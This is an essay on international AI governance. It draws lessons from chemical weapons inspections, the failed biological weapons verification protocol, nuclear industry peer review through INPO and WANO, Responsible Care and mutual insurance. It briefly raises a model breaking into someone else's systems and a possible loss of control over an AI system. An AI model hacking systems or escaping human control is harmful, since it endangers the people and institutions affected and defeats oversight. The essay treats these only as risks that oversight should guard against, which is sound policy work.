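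Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. It would be hard to put into practice. The two sides would need to define "major". An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is in some sense involved, but exercises little judgement. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile, but an outsider would struggle to establish after an attack who or what had decided to launch it.

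On the day Trump and Xi met, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The new American chip rule took effect that day. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the large disputes the meeting left open. The nuclear superpowers backed supplier controls together to keep the bomb from third countries, whereas the United States is using chip controls against China, whose cooperation a treaty would need.

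The September agreements do none of a regime's five jobs for frontier developers. They set no limits on training or release, provide for no inspections and impose no penalties. The military understanding, as Bessent described it, also requires nothing of companies that train models for civilian customers. Even the incident channel depends on people outside government, because a company's engineers will often be the first to learn that one of its models has broken into someone else's systems. Neither country's September statement requires them to tell the officials who operate the channel for their government.

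## Treaties that inspect private industry

A treaty between governments can also control what companies do. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans chemical weapons completely, and many of its inspections take place in commercial factories. Some ingredients of these weapons are also used to make inks, pesticides and plastics, so a ban that covered only military sites would leave a gap. The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

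The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. By August 2025 it had made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. By then members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

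### From the treaty to the factory

Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass a law that extends the treaty's duties to companies. Each also names a national authority, which collects information from them and escorts the inspectors. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires anyone working with certain toxic chemicals to report what they do and to admit inspectors. About 350 organisations a year supply information under the act, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

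Many countries lack such a law. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) counts 131 members with comprehensive legislation and 62 with partial legislation or none. A government in the second group may have no legal power to make a company admit inspectors. National law can also restrict inspections that the treaty allows. The US implementing act of 1998 allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

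The ban covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, even if it is not on the treaty's three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine how closely the OPCW monitors particular chemicals. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some legitimate uses but no mass market, while industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Inspectors also visit plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because their equipment might be adapted to make weapons.

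The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for companies facing inspection, gives the terms for each group.

| Group | Example | Sites open to inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Plants handling more than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
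| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plants making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | Sites making more than 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies must declare chemicals in smaller amounts than those that make them subject to inspection. For thiodiglycol, declarations start at one tonne a year and inspections at ten. For unlisted chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many nerve and blister agents, declarations start at 30 tonnes. The OPCW therefore knows about many small producers that it doesn't visit.

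Around 2012, the OPCW counted nearly 5,000 sites open to inspection, about 85% of which made only unlisted chemicals. The total may have changed since then. In Britain, the number of organisations declaring such production fell from 100 in 2012 to 66 in 2025. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. At the 2027 rate, inspecting 5,000 sites once each would take about 20 years. But the OPCW selects sites partly by risk, and it has inspected British Schedule 2 sites every three to four years on average.

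### A year at a thiodiglycol plant

Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in inks and dyes, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Iraq bought large quantities of it in the 1980s to make that weapon. A hypothetical British plant expects to produce 60 tonnes in 2026.

The company sends a forecast to the national authority, which must pass it to the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins. By 31 March 2027 the authority must report what the plant actually produced, processed and consumed. Members also declare their trade. India's forms, for instance, require imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical country by country, according to *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, issued by India's national authority, NACWC. The OPCW can then compare the shipments a seller reports with the arrivals the buyer's government reports.

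Governments often miss these deadlines. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states that reported relevant activity for 2024, 21 of them late.

Suppose the OPCW selects the plant for inspection in June 2026. Two to four inspectors arrive at a British airport, where officials check their passports and equipment. At the plant, managers have up to three hours to explain the site. The inspectors then tour the production area, laboratories, stores, waste treatment works and any disused buildings. They look for safety equipment such as special detectors or air filters, which might suggest that staff handle something more toxic than the declared product.

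Next they check the accounts, much as nuclear inspectors do. If the plant began the year with 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol and has since made 30, sold 24, used 5 in its own products and lost 1 as waste, its tanks should contain 6 tonnes. If they contain only 2, the company has to explain what happened to the other 4, which would be enough for several tonnes of mustard gas. Inspectors compare the figures with invoices, delivery notes and stock records, going back three full calendar years. They occasionally ask for samples, which plant staff take while the inspectors watch.

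An inspected company may have secrets unrelated to weapons, such as a cheaper production method or a list of customers. It can protect them through managed access, which limits what inspectors see but still lets them judge compliance. Staff may cover equipment, log off unrelated computers or limit the number of inspectors in a sensitive room. They can also let the inspectors pick one filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The British guide warns companies to use these methods sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious and a company that hides something must still show that it is complying. Before the inspectors leave, officials check that the inspectors have erased their hard drives and are not taking any documents without the company's consent.

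The inspectors draft a report within 24 hours, and a final version usually follows within two weeks. Small errors are common and normally lead only to a corrected declaration. The most serious finding is an "uncertainty", which means missing records or restricted access prevented the inspectors from confirming that no chemicals had gone to weapons. It suggests to every other member that the country is in breach. In Britain, the company could also face prosecution for keeping inadequate records or obstructing the inspectors.

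The OPCW cannot fine a company or close its plant, so any punishment comes from the company's own government under domestic law. This works well when the government wants companies to comply. Companies in Britain generally do, and all five inspections there in 2025 ended with no unresolved issues.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has never publicly reported a routine industry inspection that caught a company diverting chemicals to weapons. Inspection may have deterred companies from doing so, but few had much reason to try, since mustard gas has no lawful market.

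### When the government is the cheat

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which an international mission removed and destroyed. But the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It documented many later chemical attacks and identified Syrian forces as responsible for several.

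When a member breaks the rules, the other members can suspend its rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take the case to the UN Security Council. In April 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, so Bashar al-Assad's government lost little that it valued. Members restored the vote in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026)). The change was Assad's fall in December 2024, which the suspension did not cause. In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that his government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)).

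Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that state's territory, including undeclared sites, with 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, or 31 votes, can stop the inspection. No member had requested one in nearly three decades, according to the OPCW's October 2025 paper.

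*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five security arrangements to draw lessons for AI: the IAEA, the START nuclear treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. It examines the purpose, powers and governance of each, along with a case of suspected cheating. It argues that the authority to make challenge inspections plays a crucial role in the effectiveness of the OPCW, the body that implements the chemical weapons convention.

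The right to request a challenge inspection can deter violations even if no one uses it, but deterrence doesn't seem to explain why several governments publicly accused Syria of breaking the convention without requesting one. They had less confrontational options, including a fact-finding mission. An accuser also risks exposure of its intelligence sources, embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and a demand for inspection in return. OPCW staff can't spare governments these risks, because they have no authority to open a case themselves. When allegations about Sudan arose in 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania had to raise them.

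An AI agreement that relied on one government accusing another would probably have the same weakness. Routine inspections have been much easier to sustain because nobody has to allege a violation. But they still depend on funding, and late payments from members forced the OPCW to use up its entire reserve in October 2025.

### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

Chemical companies had reasons to resist inspectors, who would interrupt production and might learn trade secrets. They also had a reputation to repair, since Western suppliers had sold Iraq ingredients for the chemical weapons it used against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. A treaty that separated legitimate trade from weapons production offered them some protection against another scandal.

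Companies helped to shape the rules. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association and its European counterparts advised negotiators through the 1980s, particularly on confidential information. The UK government says the convention took effect in Britain after intensive consultations with the industry. From the late 1980s, governments also held trial inspections at working plants. These showed which records inspectors needed and which they could do without, so managed access had been tried in practice before companies had to accept it.

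The treaty's trade restrictions gave companies a reason to lobby for it as well as tolerate it. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and the ban on Schedule 2 trade was due to begin in 2000. In 1997 the American association warned that staying out could cost US companies up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but far more than inspections would cost. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it came into force. The trade ban was the kind of market-access condition that might have brought company C into the pact in the first section's example.

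The trade rule alone probably would not have persuaded the United States to join. The government had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it gave up little by joining. American companies also gave up little, since they could keep selling thiodiglycol and most other products as long as they accounted for them. A limit on training frontier models would restrict the product itself, so the chemical industry's support is weaker evidence of how AI companies would respond.

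### A biological ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibits biological weapons almost as completely as the later Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits chemical ones, but it has no inspectorate or routine for checking compliance. Since 1987 members have exchanged unverified annual reports on subjects such as high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Wasil and colleagues found that the treaty had 187 members and a support unit of three full-time staff.

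The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues. It operated behind a civilian front and produced large quantities of anthrax and smallpox, some of which it prepared for intercontinental missiles. Western governments learned the programme's scale only when two senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

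In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave them no right to visit the site. Without a way to verify compliance, they could not settle their suspicion, though they had not missed the weapons programme entirely.

It is uncertain whether inspectors would have done much better. In January 1991, after Pasechnik's defection, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them, but they still saw equipment that did not fit the civilian explanation, including chambers suited to testing germs in explosions. Inspection could therefore produce useful evidence even against a state determined to hide it. But Pasechnik had told the experts where to go, and routine inspectors would not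 have known unless the Soviet Union had declared the sites.

Members began to look for a remedy in 1991, when they asked experts to study possible verification measures. A negotiating group then spent six years on a protocol, and its chairman produced a complete draft in 2001. The draft would have required members to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, certain vaccine plants and some work with listed germs and toxins. A new organisation would have made random visits to declared sites with about two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much access to give. Members could also have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak, in which inspectors would have had stronger powers.

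In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said further changes to the text would not make it acceptable. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that a country could still hide serious weapons work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". He also said visits would endanger commercial secrets and American biodefence. Other governments would not go ahead without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

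Wasil and colleagues give inconsistent reasons for the rejection. Their summary attributes it to concern about proprietary information, while their case study stresses Mahley's doubt that the measures would work. Both concerns were real, and they were connected. American drug companies had spent years opposing random visits to plants that nobody had accused of violations. Partly to satisfy them, negotiators made the visits less intrusive, which left inspectors less able to find violations, the weakness Mahley later cited.

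Still, company opposition does not seem to have been decisive. European governments also had large drug industries to protect, and most were ready to accept the draft. British officials had run practice inspections at pharmaceutical sites in the 1990s and thought managed access could work there. The US government also had its own reason to dislike visits, whatever its companies wanted. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant for producing harmless germs, both for defensive research. Doubts about effectiveness and the government's own secrecy probably mattered most in 2001, while the companies' objections mattered more in the years when negotiators were weakening the draft.

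Drug companies also had more to lose than chemical companies. A few grams of thiodiglycol reveal almost nothing about how to make it cheaply, but a single cell of a valuable production strain can be enough to grow the strain again. The draft lacked a trade penalty as strong as the one that had encouraged chemical companies to support their treaty.

### What an AI inspector would see

Wasil and colleagues conclude that robust verification is essential, since the treaties with inspectors have done better than the one without. Part of that difference may come from the technologies themselves. States may have agreed to inspect chemical plants because chemicals are relatively easy to inspect, and failed to agree on inspections for biology because it is hard to inspect. If so, an AI treaty with inspections could reproduce the OPCW's results only if inspectors also had something they could see and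 count.

A data centre gives inspectors a fair amount to examine, and its owner can't move it at two days' notice. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes registers of chips, reviews of computing logs and hardware that enforces a limit on training. It cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of its models. The number of owners is also manageable. If 100 large data centres were open to inspection, an inspectorate making 241 visits a year could visit each one more than twice on average.

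But accounting for computation would be harder than accounting for thiodiglycol. A centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations a year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than 1% of that total. Inspectors who accounted for 99% of the centre's work still couldn't rule out a forbidden run. If the limit were 10²⁶, they would need to account for only about a fifth of it. A looser limit is easier to verify, but it also allows more dangerous models.

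Inspectors would also need to know what the computation was for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. A laboratory can identify mustard gas from a trace on a swab, but telling these two uses apart may require access to the software or to detailed records of the chips' activity.

The limit would also need frequent revision. Members of the chemical convention did not add a new family of nerve agents to its schedules until 2019, a year after attackers used one of them in the English city of Salisbury. That delay was tolerable because the convention's general ban already covered any chemical used as a weapon. A computing limit has no similar ban to cover what better algorithms make possible below the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the limit, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computation.

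Inspecting a model developer would be more like inspecting a biology lab. Staff could copy or delete a model's file in far less than 48 hours, and a leak during an inspection could be permanent, as when a rival steals a microbe and regrows it. An inspector would also learn little from the file itself, because someone has to test a model to judge what it can do. Even then, the developer might have a more capable version that it has not disclosed.

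Managed access would give AI companies less protection too. It works in a chemical plant because inspectors can confirm where the thiodiglycol went without learning how the company makes it so cheaply. At an AI company, the training methods and test results that matter for safety are often what its competitors would most like to know. Chip counts and electricity use are less sensitive, so the chemical convention is a reasonable model for inspecting data centres. The failed biological protocol is the better guide to the resistance inspectors would meet inside AI laboratories.

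## Industry-run safety bodies in nuclear power and chemicals

Companies that resist government inspectors have sometimes let engineers from other companies in their industry inspect the same facilities. American nuclear operators have done so since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund and govern. The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, began in the 1980s with much weaker checks.

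### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, without serious damage, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

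The accident released little radiation, but it hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, imposed new requirements on every reactor, and public opposition grew. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a book about INPO by the social scientist Joseph Rees, takes its title from the operators' realisation that one careless company could ruin the rest.

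A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. According to Trout (2025), *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. Other nuclear operators pressed them to stop, and they abruptly settled out of court.

The operators set up INPO before the end of 1979, partly in response to a presidential commission on the accident. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO now has 22 members, about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues. About a third of the technical staff are on loan, mostly from member companies, usually for 18 to 24 months. INPO wrote the report's chapter about itself, so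 its claims about the system's effectiveness deserve less trust than its description of how the system works.

In a full review, 18 to 25 people visit a plant, many of them engineers from other operators. They watch the control room crew handle simulated emergencies, observe maintenance and radiation protection, and compare what they see with standards that INPO writes with its members. A smaller team returns about two years later. INPO gives the plant a score from 1, the best, to 5, and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. An independent board also accredits the plant's training programmes every six years, and can put them on probation or withdraw accreditation.

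INPO keeps its plant scores confidential, and members may not use its information for competitive advantage. But Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives how every plant had scored. An executive with a bad plant had to sit among the people whose businesses it endangered. If embarrassment doesn't work, INPO can go to the company's board, and finally suspend the company's membership.

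Suspension from INPO would be costly because of insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the companies it insures, covers damage to nuclear plants and the cost of long outages. Trout reports that NEIL requires its customers to belong to INPO and uses INPO's evaluations in setting premiums.

A mutual needs inspectors because pooling losses gives each operator less reason to take precautions. Suppose twenty operators share all their losses equally, and one of them could reduce its expected losses by $10 million by taking a precaution that costs $1 million. Its own share of the saving would be only $500,000, so it would be better off skipping the precaution. The other nineteen would then bear an extra $9.5 million in expected losses between them, which gives them a strong reason to check on that operator and charge it more.

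American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, already covered operators' liability to the public before Three Mile Island. A 1975 law also made operators share the cost of one another's worst accidents, but they had to pay only after an accident. Neither arrangement led operators to create anything like INPO. Trout concludes that mutuals are better at making rivals police one another, and that premiums work better when companies pay them in advance. The conclusion is plausible but hard to test, because INPO, NEIL and much stricter regulation all followed the same accident.

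### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest public test came at Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. In the fullest account, a letter to a member of the company's board, INPO's president, Zack Pate, describes more than three years of warnings. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

| Date | INPO | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Finds declining performance and warns the chief executive | |
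| December 1985 | Rates the plant 5, the lowest score | |
| June 1986 | | Criticises management and fines the company |
| November 1986 | Reports some improvement and raises the score to 4 | Its chairman meets the chief executive privately |
| March 1987 | | Orders both reactors to shut down |
| September 1987 | Rates the plant 5 again | Rejects the company's claim that the fault lay mainly with the plant |
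| January 1988 | Urges the board to hold senior managers accountable | |

The NRC imposed the $200,000 fine in June 1986 for repeated errors by licensed operators. The shutdown followed a tip from six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. They complained to management about the operators' conduct and, when that failed, reported it to the NRC. Witnesses later described operators playing video games and having rubber band fights, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

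Pate blamed Philadelphia Electric's managers, who had blamed the operators. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and argued that moving the same executives into new positions would not help. He also asked the company to send copies of his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group TMIA (2019). The chief executive, James Everett, also left that year.

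Trout writes that INPO engineered the two departures by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests that INPO acted more openly, since it asked the company itself to hand over the information. Either way, INPO's criticism carried so much weight in January 1988 because the reactors had been idle for nine months and only the NRC could let them restart. The NRC had reached a similar view of the company's leadership. Its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) cites the failure of both corporate and plant management to identify and correct the problem.

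INPO had noticed the decline more than two years before the shutdown, but it could not close the plant. NEIL had arranged to receive INPO's evaluations from November 1984, but the reactors kept running. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of detection was already high, but the only loss was some uncomfortable meetings. The NRC's order increased the loss by idling two reactors, and the NRC later imposed a $1.25 million fine, its largest up to that time (Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989)). The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989, after the company described radical changes.

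The NRC didn't perform especially well either. It had known about serious problems since at least 1986 and had fined the company for some of them, but it shut the reactors only after outside engineers reported the operators' conduct. Unlike INPO, though, it had the power to close the plant.

The NRC and INPO still work closely together. The NRC uses some of INPO's operating data and can observe its evaluations if the plant's owner agrees. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and failed to report it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. The NRC's chairman, David Wright, appeared at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025 (Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)).

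### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and now produce more than 90%. A typical reactor shut itself down automatically about seven times in 1980, but many now go a year without doing so. Workers' radiation doses are near a record low. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed five reactors in the second of its five performance categories and none in the three below it.

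High output is indirect evidence of safety, because faults that threaten the core often stop the plant as well. The improvement has slowed. INPO wants to halve the number of consequential events between 2021 and 2030 but admits that this is proving difficult. Automatic shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024.

It is unclear how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, some weak plants closed, and the remaining operators gained decades of experience. Ownership changed too, and a 2012 study by the economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of plants under fewer owners were associated with a 10% improvement in operating performance. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear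 Industry* (2020), a report by the industry's trade association, NEI, credits the operators' safety culture, the NRC and its focus on the most serious risks, as well as INPO.

INPO's scores seem to reflect real differences in plant safety. Trout cites evidence that the surcharges American Nuclear Insurers adds for riskier plants correlate with both the NRC's reports and an INPO safety index. But accurate scores don't prove that INPO's visits led to the improvements.

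INPO also missed problems. It had been visiting the Davis-Besse plant for two decades when workers there discovered in 2002 that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressurised water. The discovery prompted the NRC and the industry to define what a sound safety culture involved (NEI Nuclear Notes' *Safety Culture on Frontline* (2010)). In 2003 INPO began special visits to look for leaks and corrosion of this kind.

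INPO probably made reactors safer, if only by spreading the kind of warning that never reached Three Mile Island, but it has always operated alongside the NRC.

### Operators around the world

After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, operators elsewhere also saw that an accident at one plant could damage the reputation of them all, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It copied INPO's peer reviews and exchange of information but lacked much of what made them effective. At first, members could choose whether to invite reviewers. WANO had no common insurer that could raise premiums after a bad review, and no single regulator backed it. It could not close a plant, and it could not easily threaten to expel members because expulsion would have cut off the operators that most needed help.

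In March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. Three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not raised the defences.

WANO's reviews would probably not have exposed the inadequate sea wall at Fukushima. They concentrated on how well people ran a plant and largely took its design for granted, so a team could have praised the operators without asking about the wall. Japan's regulator should have asked, but a parliamentary investigation concluded in 2012 that it had colluded with TEPCO.

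In October 2011 WANO's members agreed to hold reviews more often, at least every four years, to widen them to cover design, severe accidents and emergency preparation, and to review companies' head offices. INPO's president, James Ellis, called for an international emergency response capability "worthy of the name", as NEI Nuclear Notes (2011) reported, and WANO adopted a plan for coordinating help after an accident. Japanese operators founded a counterpart to INPO in 2012. These changes addressed much of what the earlier reviews had overlooked, but WANO still has no power to close a plant.

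WANO's Atlanta centre, which INPO runs, nonetheless has a wide membership, including two Chinese state-owned companies and operators in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. American and Chinese companies therefore take part in the same system of safety reviews without a treaty requiring them to. Governments can still limit this cooperation. INPO gives WANO its main safety documents, but increasingly complex US export controls have reduced how much it can share.

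### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies started Responsible Care the following year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. Each company assessed its own progress. For more than a decade the association required no outside audit, and it had no record of expelling members that fell short.

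Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 chemical plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the annual reports on toxic releases that US law requires. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity. Because a large pesticide factory will emit more than a small paint factory, they estimated what each plant would be expected to emit given its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were from that estimate. They compared the association's members with chemical companies that had not joined.

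Dirtier companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This looks worse for the programme because companies that started out dirty should have had easier improvements left to make. King and Lenox argue that a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because nobody checked on it or punished it.

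Companies report their own releases, so members might simply have become more honest. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, accounted for the kinds of company that choose to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar non-member plants.

The same two economists also found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its own workers, so managers have reason to use good advice on preventing one. They have less reason to use advice on reducing routine pollution, since neighbours bear most of the harm.

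Outside certification became compulsory from the mid-2000s. Martina Vidovic, Magali Delmas and Neha Khanna compared certified members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and found no clear reduction in pollution, although certification should have helped if a lack of checking was the main problem. One likely reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a proper management system, not whether it polluted less. The company also chose and paid its auditor. This kind of certification is much more likely to catch a company with no safety procedures than one whose procedures achieve little.

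AI companies also have stronger commercial reasons to fix some problems than others. Trout points out that they already have reason to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, because unreliable products lose customers. But most of the harm from a rare catastrophe would fall on other people, as it does with pollution. An industry code with no penalties would probably work best on the problems that companies already want to solve.

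### What AI companies would be missing

INPO had the advantage of a shared reputation, a common insurer, a regulator that could close plants and a small membership that included every American nuclear operator. Its members also had little reason to fear competition from one another, because most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies. Their customers could not switch to another company after an accident, whereas an AI company's customers can.

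Suppose one AI company has 40% of a market worth 100 and two rivals have 30% each. A scandal at the largest company drives half of its customers to the rivals, in equal numbers, and shrinks the whole market by 10%. Each rival then has 40% of 90, or 36, up from 30. The rivals lose money only if the market shrinks by more than a quarter. Electricity companies in the same position would have gained no customers, so any shrinkage would have hurt them.

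AI companies therefore have some reason to police one another to prevent a disaster on the scale of Three Mile Island, but much less reason to police ordinary misconduct. Even the fear of disaster is weaker if executives think the first company to build superhuman AI will win outright, as Trout argues many do, because a damaged reputation matters less to someone who expects the contest to end soon. He also warns that good intentions would not be enough. If several well-meaning companies each judge for themselves whether a powerful model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and the more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

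Airlines offer some hope because they share safety information even though they compete on the same routes. American pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. In the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers and the regulator also formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which studied accident data and agreed on remedies. It reported an 83% fall in the risk of death on US commercial flights over the following decade. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, and argue that voluntary schemes can use AI companies' expertise without burdening them excessively.

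Simpson and colleagues chose aviation and nuclear power, two industries in which voluntary schemes had been key to improving safety. Their comparison can show how such schemes succeed, but not how often. Some do not succeed, as Responsible Care in the chemical industry shows. Aviation and nuclear power also both have regulators that can ground aircraft or close plants.

Safety reports from AI companies could also reveal more sensitive information than those from airlines. An AI company that explains how it discovered a dangerous ability might reveal how to produce it, whereas an airline gives away little by reporting that a warning light confused its pilots. INPO borrows staff from other operators, which would be particularly awkward in AI because engineers from Google, for example, would examine OpenAI's unreleased models. Permanent staff with no job to return to at a rival would be safer,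 although competition law might still restrict what the companies could agree through such a body.

The small number of frontier AI companies should make cooperation easier. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked at six attempts by scientists or companies to control a dangerous technology and found that a small field, visible risks and a threat of government regulation seemed to help. One case was the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, where four companies held 80% of the market and large pharmaceutical customers put pressure on them. As Loke acknowledges, six cases, most of them from biotechnology, cannot support firm conclusions.

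INPO's history suggests that the number of members matters less than whether every operator joins. It began with several dozen companies, but no operator stayed outside. That was possible because running a reactor required a federal licence, so everybody knew who the operators were. A company can train a frontier model without a licence, and a body of only American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Trout sees the beginnings of an AI counterpart to INPO in the Frontier Model Forum, the leading companies' safety association, but thinks it has a very long way to go.

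Trout proposes filling the gap with compulsory insurance. Governments would require frontier AI companies to buy large amounts of cover for specified catastrophes, and would not let a company use an insurer that it alone owned. This would push the companies towards setting up a mutual insurer, owned jointly, that could inspect its members, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the study.

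The nuclear record offers some evidence that insurers can price rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. An official study in the 1970s had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But the insurers knew what kind of accident they were pricing. Insurers did not foresee an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion, and a loss of control over an AI system might surprise them in the same way.

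NEIL is also an imperfect precedent for AI. It insures its members' own plants, which have a known value. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm outsiders, so an AI mutual would have to cover liability. But a company has little reason to insure against damage that no court would make it pay for. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion. Beyond that, governments or the victims would bear the loss, and premiums would not reflect the full danger. A mutual might therefore reduce the risk of many kinds of serious accidents but do least to prevent the very worst.

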